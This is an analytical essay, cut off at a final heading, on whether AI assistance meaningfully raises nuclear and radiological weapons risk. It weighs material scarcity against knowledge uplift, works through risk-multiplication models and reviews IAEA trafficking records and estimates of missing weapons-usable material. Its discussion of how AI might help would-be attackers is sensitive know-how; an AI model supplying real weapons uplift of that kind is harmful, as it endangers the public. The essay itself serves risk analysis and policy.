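# AI Knowledge and Nuclear Material: When Does Information Change the Risk of Nuclear and Radiological Weapons?

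## Knowledge, material and the risk in question

Nuclear weapons get their explosive force from reactions in atomic nuclei, while radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and governments have tried for decades to keep that number down by guarding both the specialist knowledge and the rare material needed to build them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to the knowledge, because anyone with a phone can now ask a chatbot about nuclear physics and get a mostly competent answer. Does it matter that an AI can explain the physics if a would-be attacker cannot get the material?

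Many specialists think knowledge from AI matters little to the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, takes this view in its *Research Update* (2026), which calls access to material the "principal bottleneck", the step that most limits whether an attempt can succeed. Other specialists think the word "bottleneck" oversimplifies the problem. One difficulty is that "nuclear and radiological" covers events that have different requirements and do very different amounts of harm.

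### Three outcomes

A nuclear explosion is the worst case and the hardest to bring about. A terrorist group would need either a state-built weapon or an improvised device containing stolen weapons-usable material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. At worst, the harm could approach that of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where two bombs killed more than a hundred thousand people. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study requested by the US Congress, found that states control almost all of the weapons, material and design expertise. The study committee did not foresee an imminent attack of this kind.

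Spreading radioactive material is much easier than building a nuclear weapon. Hospitals, factories and laboratories use radioactive sources, which are easier to obtain than material that could produce a nuclear explosion. The best-known radiological weapon is the dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Another is a hidden source that irradiates people who pass by. The National Academies committee thought terrorists were more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear device because the material is more available, but it judged the risk to life to be "dramatically lower". Most of the damage would be economic and psychological. The committee knew of no terrorist group that had acquired a dirty bomb or any nuclear device in the fifteen years before its study.

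An attacker who sabotages a nuclear facility does not need to possess any material, because it is already on the site. The scarce resource is access to the site and to the safety systems that keep the radiation in. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, point to Chernobyl as a possible outcome, with radiation effects that remain significant nearly forty years later. Chernobyl was an accident, though, at a reactor without the strong containment building that surrounds most power reactors elsewhere, so it is better treated as an upper limit on the harm than as the likely result. By contrast, when an unidentified saboteur caused the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium to shut down automatically in August 2014, no radiation escaped.

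In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, brought AI developers together with nuclear security experts. The experts named the two most severe events as theft of material usable in a nuclear device and sabotage that badly harms people and the environment. The project excluded radioactive sources to keep its scope narrow, which makes sense when ranking dangers by possible deaths but not by likelihood.

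### What makes a material weapons-usable

Uranium is not rare. Robert Kelley, a veteran of the US nuclear weapons complex, told Trimmer in an interview for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that uranium ore is found in many parts of the world and that even a very large theft of it would not be a serious proliferation risk.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defines fissile materials as those that can sustain an explosive chain reaction of splitting atoms. In natural uranium, fewer than one atom in a hundred is the fissile kind, uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. These two forms, or isotopes, behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary refining cannot separate them. Raising the share of uranium-235, known as enrichment, takes specialised industrial plants that only a handful of states have. Kelley estimates that even a state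 would need months of work and millions of dollars to turn uranium concentrate into weapons-grade material. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. A reactor has to make it and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the used fuel, and both kinds of facility are hard to hide.

| Material | What it is | Could it produce a nuclear explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Uranium as miners find it, including the concentrate known as yellowcake | No, unless a state-scale industry first enriches it |
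| Depleted uranium | What remains after enrichment, with even less uranium-235 than natural uranium | No |
| Low-enriched uranium | Ordinary fuel for power reactors | No, without much further enrichment |
| Highly enriched uranium | Uranium with a far larger share of uranium-235 | Yes, at high enough enrichment |
| Separated plutonium | Plutonium that a chemical plant has extracted from used reactor fuel | Yes |
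| Radioactive sources | Material made for medicine, industry or research | No |

Kelley complains that press reports treat all of these as one threat. A material's radioactivity is a poor guide to its place in the table. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, says depleted uranium is less radioactive than natural uranium, and alarming headlines about "uranium" may refer to nothing more dangerous than depleted uranium. A strong medical source can injure someone who stands too near it and still be of no use in a nuclear explosive.

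An attacker might not need to build an enrichment industry, because states have already produced weapons-usable material for their arsenals and for some civilian purposes, and the attacker could try to steal or buy it. The material is scarce because it is difficult to produce and because its owners protect it with armed guards, fortified barriers and computer security. An AI system would have to make production easier or weaken that protection before it changed anyone's supply of material, and explaining how a chain reaction works does neither.

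### What an AI system might supply

Information uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system's help than without it. A person without AI still has search engines, textbooks, university courses and perhaps a knowledgeable friend, so uplift is only what the AI adds to these. Case Lackner and Kara accept that a non-state group might be able to build a crude nuclear device from information already public. If they are right, an AI that merely repeats that information provides little uplift, even if the conversation looks alarming. Some of the experts they consulted made a similar point about speed, noting that computers could sift large amounts of data well before the newest models arrived.

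Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, use "uplift" more narrowly, to mean giving novices skills and knowledge they could not otherwise reach. They use "raising the ceiling" to mean making skilled and well-resourced actors more capable still. The distinction is useful, but both effects are measured against the actor's starting point. A trained engineer starts with more knowledge than a student, so the same chatbot answer can help the student a lot and the engineer not at all.

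The simplest kind of help AI can give is facts. Even when the facts are public, this mostly saves newcomers time and helps them understand, because they may not know where to look or be able to follow the textbook. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 as finding that AI systems can "lower existing expertise barriers" by combining scattered information and tailoring advice to the user. That finding concerns biological and chemical weapons, where the materials are less scarce, so it should not be applied unchanged to nuclear and radiological weapons.

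Guidance through problems goes further, because a user can describe what went wrong and the system can suggest a cause and a next step. This matters because much technical skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, and a good adviser can sometimes substitute for years of practice. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the report, lists troubleshooting laboratory procedures among the things AI can do in biology and chemistry, but reports substantial uncertainty about the effect on real-world risk.

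Experts disagree about how far AI can make up for a lack of hands-on skill in nuclear work. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can record experts' insights and suggest fixes, but hold that it cannot replace hands-on skill. Many of their interviewees said that anyone who needs an AI for basic technical questions is probably unable to act on the answers. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, think that AI may well reduce the barrier that tacit knowledge poses. Neither pair tested their view on people doing the work. Bajema and Zarka relied on a survey, interviews and a workshop, and Allison and Herzog on a literature review and a formal model.

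Bajema and Zarka also describe AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out for the user with little supervision, using the internet and other software. Agents were still a developing product when they wrote in September 2025, and are ordinary now. Unlike better answers, agents change the comparison by removing the user's need to understand each step or find the time to do it. But an agent acts through a computer, so it can complete an analysis or write a program but cannot handle physical objects. Bajema and Zarka expect that limit to loosen if AI and robotics are combined, though even a capable robot would need material to work on.

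### States and non-state groups

A non-state group cannot realistically run an enrichment industry, so it would have to get weapons-usable material from a state. The National Academies committee concluded that a terrorist nuclear attack would require a state's complicity, the failure of its controls or the failure of the state itself. Greater knowledge of weapon physics causes none of these. Bajema and Zarka point out that conventional weapons are usually much easier to acquire, use and control, and that few non-state actors interested in weapons of mass destruction have taken tangible action.

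A government with enough money, time and political will can build the industry. Its material problem is then one of production, and of what happens if other governments notice. Allison and Herzog take from the political scientist Vipin Narang a description of how states respond to that danger: some hedge, by building up civilian capability and putting off the decision; some hide a secret programme; some sprint for a weapon in the open. The choice depends a good deal on the chance of detection. To reason about it, Allison and Herzog define a Relative Advantage Index,

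RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t),

where P(t) stands for a state's ability to conceal a programme at time t and D(t) for the international community's ability to detect one. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30 and detection has the advantage. If AI and other commercial technologies raise P quickly while detection improves only in occasional jumps after a crisis, the index can climb above zero, and hiding starts to look attractive. The authors chose the numbers to illustrate a widely held view of the present balance, and they say that the model is no forecast. Its value is in showing what kind of help would matter to a state: help that replaces scarce specialists, or that makes a programme harder to see.

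States are also better placed to use such help. The experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought that technically strong states would gain the most from AI, because they can combine it with their own specialists and private data. Even for these states, Bajema and Zarka sum up the effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI might speed up a programme that already has material, equipment and staff, without making nuclear weapons accessible to those who have none of these.

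Some actors don't fit neatly into the division between states and everyone else. The National Academies committee worried about armed groups with close ties to governments. Kelley worries about private individuals with resources comparable to a government's, who would have the same options as a state. Some of them already lead in fields that states once kept to themselves, such as enrichment and rocketry.

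### Does material settle the matter?

One argument is that AI advice adds little to the risk of a nuclear explosion because it cannot replace the weapons-usable material required. Much of the relevant science has been public for decades, and easier access to it does little for a plan that would fail for lack of material anyway. Ian Stewart, who directs the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, applies this argument even to states. In Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026), he says that AI cannot "magic up" fissile material and that there is no evidence of language models passing on the tacit knowledge that weapons work demands.

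Those who doubt the argument rarely deny that material is scarce, but they object that it treats the supply of material as fixed, whatever people know. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, call acquiring weapons-usable material the most significant technical barrier to a nuclear weapon, but report that several of their interviewees feared AI could help lower it. The Frontier Model Forum also emphasizes material, yet describes AI as a possible "accelerant" for people trying to get past the security around it. On this view, the argument treats knowledge too broadly, because knowledge of weapon physics may well be of little use while other kinds of knowledge are quite useful.

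Knowledge can also change what people attempt. The National Academies committee worried that technical information online could encourage groups to seek nuclear material, and Allison and Herzog suggest that states once put off by the complexity of a bomb may now see it as feasible. An attempt that fails for lack of material is still a crime, and may be a dangerous one. The argument that scarce material limits the risk applies to nuclear explosions. It is much weaker for dirty bombs, because their material is easier to get, and for sabotage it has to be about access instead of scarcity.

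So far, the argument that material matters more than knowledge seems stronger for a non-state group that wants a nuclear explosion, since its critics have mostly offered possibilities. But expert agreement is weaker evidence for it than the number of reports suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's update and the paper by Case Lackner and Kara came from the same workshops, which the Forum funded. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and describe the result as a range of responses, not a consensus. Bajema and Zarka used expert judgement because they found few historical cases and little data on AI in weapons programmes. Experts disagree even within the James Martin Center, where Stewart, Bajema and Herzog all have posts but only Herzog thinks machine expertise may soon replace skilled people.

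## How scarce material limits the value of knowledge: the theory

People who call material the bottleneck and people who dislike that term often agree on the facts but disagree about how the difficulties at different stages of an attempt combine. Simple arithmetic helps show what each side assumes.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a non-state group wants to cause a nuclear explosion. It must acquire weapons-usable material, then build a device, then use it. Treat each step as a closed box with a chance of success written on the lid. As long as each chance assumes that the earlier steps went well, the chance that the whole attempt succeeds is the product of the three:

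P = a × b × u,

where a is the chance of acquiring the material, b is the chance of building a working device given the material, and u is the chance of using the device once the group has one.

In an example with invented numbers, a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acquiring the material, a 20% chance of then building a device and a 50% chance of then using it, so the overall risk is 1 in 10,000. If an AI system doubles the chance of building a device, the overall risk also doubles, which adds only 1 in 10,000. If the material is easy to get, with a 1 in 2 chance of acquiring it, the overall risk starts at 5% and the same doubling adds five percentage points. The same help from AI therefore adds 500 times as much risk when the material is easy to get.

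| Invented case | Acquire | Build | Use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Building twice as likely | 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Building certain | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 5 in 10,000 |
| Acquisition certain | 100% | 20% | 50% | 1,000 in 10,000 (10%) |
| Material easy to get | 1 in 2 | 20% | 50% | 500 in 10,000 (5%) |
| Material easy to get, building twice as likely | 1 in 2 | 40% | 50% | 1,000 in 10,000 (10%) |

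Some of the argument about AI is therefore about whether to measure the change in risk as a ratio or a difference. "AI doubles the risk" and "AI adds one chance in 10,000" can both be true of the same chatbot. The ratio is easier to estimate because it doesn't require guessing a or u. The difference depends on both, but it matters more for deciding how much to worry.

Each factor also has a ceiling, since no chance can exceed 100%. The chance of building starts at 20% in the example, so it can rise at most fivefold, and even a flawless adviser on building could push the overall risk no higher than 1 in 2,000. The chance of acquisition could rise a thousandfold. Doubling either chance has the same effect on the overall risk, so calling acquisition the "bottleneck" in this model can mean only that its chance has the most room to rise.

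A government that makes its own material is closer to the last two rows of the table, so the same help with building would add far more to its chances.

### The weakest link

The word "bottleneck" suggests something stricter than this. On a production line the slowest machine sets the output, and speeding up any other machine achieves nothing. The equivalent for an attack is a weakest-link model, in which the overall chance equals the smallest of the separate chances:

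P = min(a, b, u).

With the invented numbers, P is 1 in 1,000 whether the chance of building a device is 20%, 40% or 100%. Better knowledge of how to build one does not raise P as long as acquiring the material remains the hardest step.

The product model usually describes an attempt better, because a group that has acquired material can still fail afterwards. The strict model would be right in one special case, where every group able to acquire material could also do everything else. Even then, b and u would have to describe all the groups that might try, not only those that got past the earlier steps. Stewart's argument about fissile material fits either model. But the strict model implies that help with building is harmless, while the product model implies only that it is worth little while material stays scarce. The difference matters to a developer deciding what a chatbot may answer,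 because even a small added chance of a very large disaster may be worth preventing.

### What three fixed numbers leave out

Both models describe a single attempt, but the risk over time also depends on how many groups try. If n groups each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, which is close to n × P when P is small. Ten attempts instead of one would raise the invented risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. That is a larger increase than perfect knowledge of building could produce, and the number of attempts, unlike a probability, isn't capped at 100%. But any groups that tried only because of AI would probably be less capable than those that would have tried anyway, so multiplying by ten likely overstates the effect.

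The models also hold the chance of acquiring material fixed as knowledge changes. If AI could double that chance as well as the chance of building a device, the risk in the invented example would rise to 4 in 10,000, and the scarcity of material would no longer be a reason to dismiss AI's help. Determining whether AI can do that requires evidence from outside the formula.

The steps may not be independent. Money, discipline and good judgement help at every stage, so a group that acquires material is probably more capable than average. Suppose 20% of all groups could build a device if given the material, but 80% of the groups able to acquire it could. The correct figure for b is then 80%, and the overall risk is 4 in 10,000 instead of 1. More knowledge would also make less difference, because b could rise by only a quarter, from 80% to 100%. Ignoring the link between the steps would therefore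 understate the risk and overstate the effect of AI on building.

In a long chain of steps, correlation between the hurdles can greatly change the chance of success. If twenty independent hurdles each stop half of all groups, about one group in a million clears them all. If instead half of all groups can clear every hurdle and the other half can clear none, each hurdle taken alone still stops half, but the chance of clearing all twenty is one in two, the same result the weakest-link formula gives.

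### One in a billion, or 29% in a decade

Two well-known estimates apply this kind of multiplication to nuclear terrorism and reach opposite conclusions.

Mueller, a political scientist, argues in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that fear of a terrorist bomb is badly overblown. He lists twenty hurdles that a group would have to clear, only one or two of which involve building the device. With an even chance at each hurdle, which he considers absurdly generous, the group's chance of success would be 1 in 1,048,576. With a one-in-three chance at each, which he finds somewhat more realistic, it would be about 1 in 3.5 billion. A hundred attempts would raise the odds of at least one success only to roughly 1 in 10,000 under the first assumption and 1 in 35 million under the second, and he expects governments to learn from each failure which gap to close.

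In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, an article-length version of the argument published in Issues in Science and Technology, Mueller adds that some risks are low enough to live with even when the outcome would be catastrophic. He points out that Britain could kill millions of Americans at any time with its submarine-launched missiles, and hardly anyone worries about it. He still favours cheap precautions, including better security for existing stocks of material.

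Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, is far more alarming. Bunn, a nuclear policy researcher at Harvard, supposes that two groups in the world have both the ambition and some chance of success. Each has a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year, which works out at 0.6 attempts a year between them. He allows four routes to the material, with chances of success that run from 5% to 30%. Weighted by how often he expects groups to choose each route, the chance of acquisition comes to 20%. He then puts the chance of turning the material into a working device at 40%, and the chance of delivering and detonating it at 70%:

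0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056.

That is 5.6% per attempt. At 0.6 attempts a year it becomes 3.4% a year, and 29% over a decade.

The two sets of numbers lead to very different conclusions about AI. The table below assumes that a perfect adviser makes success at building the weapon certain and changes nothing else. For Mueller's chain, it counts building as two of the twenty hurdles.

| Inputs | Chance per attempt | If building were certain |
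|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Bunn | 5.6% | 14% |
| Mueller, even chance at each hurdle | about 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 260,000 |
| Mueller, one in three at each hurdle | about 1 in 3.5 billion | about 1 in 390 million |

Under Bunn's figures, knowing how to build a weapon would matter a great deal. It would raise the risk over a decade from 29% to about 60%, because he thinks a determined group has a fair chance of getting the material. Under Mueller's figures, the proportional increase is larger, but the resulting risk is still negligible. Someone who accepts Bunn's inputs therefore has good reason to worry about AI help with building. The claim that material is the bottleneck offers little reassurance, because acquisition is the harder step in his example by only a factor of two.

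### How much depends on guesses

Almost all of the gap between the two estimates comes from the inputs Bunn and Mueller chose. Bunn's chance of success per attempt is nearly 60,000 times the higher of Mueller's two estimates. Yet a group with an 87% chance of clearing each of Mueller's twenty hurdles would succeed about as often as Bunn assumes. So they disagree about whether a typical hurdle stops one group in eight or one in two, and nobody has data that would settle it.

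Small errors compound over a long chain of steps. If terrorists have an 80% chance at each of Mueller's hurdles instead of 50%, their overall chance rises from one in a million to about 1 in 87. The estimate also depends on how many hurdles he chose to list. Mueller remarks that he could have made the list longer, and that one of his entries could as easily be three. Splitting that entry and giving each part the same even chance would have cut the estimate fourfold, though the actual risk would be the same. He recognises that his hurdles may not be fully independent, and replies that even a thousandfold correction would leave his less generous estimate at 1 in 3.5 million. That reply works if the steps are modestly linked, but not if a few highly capable groups, which matter most, are good at nearly all of them.

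Bunn's chain has few steps, so his errors compound less, but his inputs are also guesses. The rate of attempts is the best supported. He counts between three and six known attempts over fifteen years, which implies that each of two groups had a 10% to 20% chance of making an attempt in a given year. He raises this to 30% to allow for undetected attempts. At 10%, with everything else unchanged, the risk over a decade would be 11% instead of 29%. In his own variations, the risk falls to 8% if the chances of both acquisition and building are halved, and to 14% with a programme of better security for material. In the second variation, he assumes that groups would try less often once their prospects looked worse, which is the reverse of the worry that AI might encourage them.

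Bunn offers his numbers as "one plausible estimate" and invites readers who disagree to substitute their own. He also warns that the choice of model usually creates more uncertainty than the numbers fed into it, but he does not try to measure this model uncertainty.

Michael Levi, whose book *On Nuclear Terrorism* appeared in 2007, objects to the whole method. Mueller quotes him as saying that a quantitative approach to something so complex and so poorly understood normally becomes "intractable or meaningless". Levi made this objection before Mueller's book appeared, so it applies to this kind of reasoning in general rather than to Mueller's figures. Yet Mueller also reports a calculation by Levi himself, in which a group that faces ten barriers, with an 80% chance of passing each, has about a 10% chance of success.

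Levi, however, uses the arithmetic to argue that a group facing a 10% chance of success might decide not to try. In *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of Levi's book, Potter explains that attackers have to succeed at every step, so defenders need to stop them only once and several mediocre defences can add up to a good one. Many terrorist groups will risk their members' lives but not on an operation they expect to fail, so a defence that makes failure likely may deter them as well as stop them. If Levi is right, an AI system that made a group overconfident could lead to more attempts without improving the chance that any of them would succeed.

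Levi places himself between the two camps. According to the Wilson Center, which hosted a talk by him, he described a debate split between "nuclear zealots", who regard an attack as nearly certain, and "nuclear atheists", who put the odds close to zero, and he called for a third school of "pragmatic agnostics". When asked in another debate how likely an attack on the United States was, he answered "I doubt anyone knows" and added that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention. Lewis reports that exchange in *More Nuclear Terrorism* and concludes that such models are useful only for deciding where to direct money and effort. Bunn had similarly told Lewis that a systematic approach helps people find out where they disagree.

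*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) gives the fullest criticism of both estimates. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of past crashes, but nuclear terrorism has no such record, so every probability depends on expert judgement. Experts can judge rare events well when they have similar cases to compare, but Downes and Hobbs argue that here they have too few. For example, Bunn's figures for one of his four routes rest on the experience of two groups, neither of which succeeded. Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning that there is too little evidence for any number to be meaningful, and note that published estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the lowest figure, Mueller's, is per attempt, while the highest is for a whole decade. The highest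 comes from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist (not the Allison who wrote with Herzog), who called an attack on America within a decade more likely than not.

Downes and Hobbs also object to the structure of these models. Engineers developed this kind of step-by-step multiplication for machines such as reactors, whose parts fail at measurable rates, but terrorists change their plans. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination. A modeller who assigns a fixed chance to each choice a group might make assumes what the model should explain. Bunn concedes that adversaries adapt, but his formula doesn't account for this. Downes and Hobbs would keep the models to organise arguments among experts, but stop treating the results as forecasts.

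Their scepticism goes a little too far, because the years without an attack do provide some evidence. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told Congress that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city in the next year was perhaps 20%, though he allowed that it could be 10%. In Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007), Jeffrey Lewis thought the chance was about a tenth of Garwin's 20%, because fissile material is so hard to acquire. Yearly risks compound quickly. NDU Press (2018) gives the example of a 10% yearly chance, which becomes a near certainty over fifty years. If Garwin's 20% had held every year since 2007, the chance of getting this far without an attack would have been about 1 in 70.

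Bunn's estimate of 3.4% a year is much harder to rule out, because even if it were exactly right, the world would have had an even chance of going twenty years without an attack. Governments may also have lowered the odds in the meantime, since Mueller reported that by 2010 Russia already secured its material much better than it had ten or fifteen years earlier. The absence of attacks is therefore strong evidence against the highest estimates, but not enough to choose between Bunn's and Mueller's. There is more evidence about acquisition alone, because police sometimes recover stolen material and discover failed sales.

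## What the trafficking databases record

The main official record of stolen, lost and smuggled nuclear material is the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB), which the IAEA set up in 1995 and which covers incidents from 1993 onwards. Researchers have also compiled databases, largely from public reports. These records are the best evidence on how often weapons-usable material escapes control, and so help in estimating the chance of acquisition, which Bunn and Mueller had to guess. But they include only known cases, so anyone who uses them has to estimate how many others there were.

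### How the ITDB works

Governments report incidents to the IAEA voluntarily. Each of the 145 participating states names an official contact, who sends the agency a form describing each incident. The details are confidential. According to Nuclear Engineering International, only participating states have full access to them, while Interpol and a few other international bodies have limited access. Everyone else relies on the totals that the IAEA publishes in a yearly fact sheet.

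The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* defines an incident as any event in which nuclear or other radioactive material is outside regulatory control. This includes theft, loss, illegal possession, unauthorised disposal and the discovery of uncontrolled material, whether or not the material crossed a border. Failed attempts also count. An attempted sale of uranium and a load of contaminated scrap metal each add one incident to the total.

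The IAEA then sorts the incidents into three groups, depending on whether the reporting state's information connects them with trafficking or malicious use. Trafficking means deliberately moving or trading the material without authority, particularly with criminal intent. The fact sheet of March 2026 has these totals for 1993 to 2025:

| Group | Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
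|---|---|---|---|
| I | Confirmed or likely | 359 | Nearly 8% |
| II | Undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| III | Unlikely or ruled out | 3,147 | 68% |
| All | | 4,626 | 100% |

Group II is three times the size of Group I, and most of its incidents involve stolen or missing material. The IAEA (2019) noted that a trafficking case can begin with a theft or disappearance. If every incident in Group II were trafficking, this kind of crime would account for 32% of incidents instead of 8%. That assumption is extreme, because many thieves want the equipment or its scrap value and may not know that it contains anything radioactive. But the 8% includes only cases that states could explain, so the true share may well be higher.

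The IAEA also includes scams in Group I, in which someone offers harmless material as nuclear or radioactive, because a scam may reveal that somebody intends to acquire or supply the real thing. BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) reported that almost 86% of the Group I incidents since 1993 were trafficking and under 2% were malicious use, with scams and frauds making up the rest. VOA put the group at 350 incidents at that time, so somewhat more than 40 were scams. Neither Nuclear Engineering International nor Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives a similar breakdown of the later total of 359. If the proportions have held, about 45 of those are scams.

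Scams can make up most of the Group I incidents in a single year. In 2022 they accounted for three of the five, leaving two cases of nuclear trafficking. The IAEA (2023) said that attempted scams had been rising.

### The trend, and why recent years look quiet

In 2025, 34 states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 in 2024. The increase came from states reporting older cases, so it does not show that more material went astray in 2025. The yearly number rose until 2007 and has since fluctuated around an average of about 180. Part of that rise also came from a change in one state's reporting practice in 2006 and 2007.

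Scott Purvis, who manages this information at the IAEA, told Power Technology that Group I incidents, by contrast, had gradually fallen from a peak of 20 a year in the mid-2000s to six in 2019. There were five in 2022, six in 2023 and three in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). None of those three involved plutonium or highly enriched uranium, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's Japanese-language summary, *IAEAのインシデント及び不正取引データベース(ITDB)に係る2025年版ファクトシートの概要*. The authorities seized all the material.

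These yearly counts can be misleading. The Group I total rose by 59, from 285 at the end of 2018 to 344 at the end of 2022, but the counts for 2019 and 2022 add up to only 11. Unless 2020 and 2021 had unusually many cases, the IAEA must have received late reports of older cases or moved existing ones into the group. The IAEA warns that investigations take time and that the latest figures are likely to rise. A low count for the most recent year is therefore weak evidence of a decline, though a low count over a decade is stronger evidence.

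### What the material was

Only 14% of ITDB incidents involved nuclear material, while 60% involved other radioactive material, mostly from industry and medicine, and 26% involved contaminated or other material. Most of the 14% involved substances that cannot produce a nuclear explosion, since natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium also count as nuclear material.

Some of the fact sheets count weapons-usable material separately. Among the 270 incidents in Group I at the end of 2016, the IAEA (2017) counted 12 with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium, excluding smoke detectors and certain instruments that contain a little plutonium. Two years later the group had grown by 15 incidents, but the two counts had not changed. So about one in twenty of the most serious incidents involved weapons-usable material. Group II had four more such cases. Group III had another 19, and the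 IAEA expressed concern that highly enriched uranium kept turning up in metal sent for recycling.

The independent Database on Nuclear Smuggling, Theft and Orphan Radiation Sources (DSTO) has a similar breakdown. It began at Stanford University in 1999 and moved to the University of Salzburg in 2004. It covers cases since 1991, including both those that governments have confirmed and unconfirmed ones from public reports. When Zaitseva, one of its founders, described it in *Nuclear Trafficking* (2010), it held just over 2,440 cases, about a fifth of which involved nuclear material. Of those roughly 500 cases, almost 60% involved low-grade material such as uranium ore and yellowcake, and another 30% involved low-enriched uranium. Fifty involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but Zaitseva considered only 26 of these credible, about 1% of the database.

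Nuclear material was much more common in the 415 cases in which somebody hoped to profit from a sale. Of these, 58% involved nuclear material alone. People who look for a secret buyer tend to offer uranium, most of it useless for a nuclear explosive, while people who steal a gauge from a building site may not care what is inside it.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies has run a third database, which is public. The quality of its information varies considerably, and it covers only recent years, so it is little help with the 1990s, when most of the serious cases occurred.

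Comparing DSTO with the ITDB gives a rough measure of what voluntary reporting misses. In 2004 Zaitseva and Steinhausler, the two founders of DSTO, knew of 25 highly credible cases involving weapons-usable material. States had confirmed 17 of them to the IAEA but had never reported the other eight, even though government officials had publicly acknowledged them. By 2010 Zaitseva counted 19 confirmed cases, which involved a little over 8 kg in total, and seven others, which involved almost 31 kg. One of the seven predates the ITDB's first year, and a single attempted theft of 18.5 kg makes up most of the difference in weight. Still, the ITDB at that time included only three of the eight cases that involved a kilogram or more, and about a fifth of the total weight.

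### Twenty-one seizures

*Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* (Stanev and Fetter, 2017) used the DSTO records to estimate how much material the police had not found. Stanev and Fetter counted 21 publicly reported seizures of weapons-usable material between 1992 and 2015. The seized material weighed 19.72 kg, of which 19.35 kg was highly enriched uranium and 0.37 kg was plutonium. They left out the attempted theft of 18.5 kg because nobody had definitively confirmed it.

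Going by the amounts Zaitseva lists, seven seizures account for about 96% of the 19.72 kg, and the last of the seven was in 2000. Everything police seized from 2001 to 2015 weighed about 270 grams. Roughly half of the 19.72 kg was uranium enriched to 20% or 21%, the bottom of the range that counts as highly enriched. This low enrichment may explain why the IAEA dates the last kilogram-scale seizure of potentially weapons-usable material to 1994, while Zaitseva lists two later ones, in 1995 and 2000, both at about 21%.

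Government accounts cannot show how much is missing. Stanev and Fetter point out that American records of plutonium fall about 2,400 kg short of what the country produced or acquired, almost certainly because of errors in measurement and bookkeeping, and that there is no evidence of theft. An error that size would swamp any plausible loss. They therefore worked from the seizures. If r is the weight seized and x is the weight still outside control, the share recovered is

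t = r / (r + x).

Nobody knows t. With r rounded to 20 kg, another 20 kg is missing if the recovery rate is one half, 80 kg if it is one fifth, and 180 kg if it is one tenth.

Stanev and Fetter first assumed complete ignorance of the recovery rate, treating every value as equally likely. The chance that less than X kilograms is missing is then X / (X + 20), which gives a 50% chance of less than 20 kg and a 75% chance of less than 60 kg. They next used recovery rates from other black markets. Authorities seize perhaps 6–16% of the heroin in the United States, 24–43% of the cocaine, 4–19% of poached African ivory and 6–20% of stolen art. If nuclear material is similar, the median estimate of the missing amount is between 65 and 95 kg.

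Another method estimates the recovery rate from how much the number of seizures varies from year to year. If smugglers made the same number of attempts every year and police caught nearly all of them, the number of seizures would hardly change, so more variation implies a lower recovery rate. There were too few weapons-usable cases for this, so Stanev and Fetter used seizures of all radioactive materials in one region. The numbers varied so much that the simplest version of the model produced a negative recovery rate, which is impossible. Dropping the busiest year gave 24%, and correcting for the extra variation gave about 15%. The obvious reason for the variation is that attempts rose and fell with economic and political conditions, whereas the model assumes they stay constant.

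The last method comes from ecology. Biologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many in the next catch are marked. Stanev and Fetter treated two seizures from the same source as an animal caught twice. With one such match among the 21 seizures, they estimated about 105 parcels in total, give or take 70.

Together, these methods suggest that 40 to 110 kg is missing. But no seizure in the list exceeded 5 kg, and there might be larger parcels that police have never found. Correcting for that possibility roughly doubles the estimate, to between 90 and 250 kg, which Stanev and Fetter describe as enough for up to ten nuclear weapons.

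They call their assumptions "highly questionable". The figure of ten weapons needs particular caution because the calculation adds up uranium of every enrichment as if it were the same. Some of the material counted as "outside control" may also be lost or abandoned rather than for sale. On the other hand, smugglers who know what they have would presumably take more care with it than with a stolen gauge, which would make the true recovery rate lower than the model's. Zaitseva quotes a Russian security service assessment from the mid-1990s that put the rate at 30–40%. With 20 kg seized, that would leave 30 to 47 kg missing. Some material probably remains unrecovered, and the amount could plausibly be anything from a few kilograms to a few hundred.

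### Few seizures or little trade?

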